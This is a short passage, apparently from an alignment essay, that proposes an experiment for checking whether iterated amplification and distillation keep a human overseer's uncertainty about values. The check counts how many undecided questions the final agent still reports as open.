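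Researchers do not need to know any moral truths to test whether iterated amplification preserves a human overseer's uncertainty about values. They could collect questions on which the overseer is undecided, run several rounds of amplification and distillation, and count how many of those questions the final agent still reports as open.
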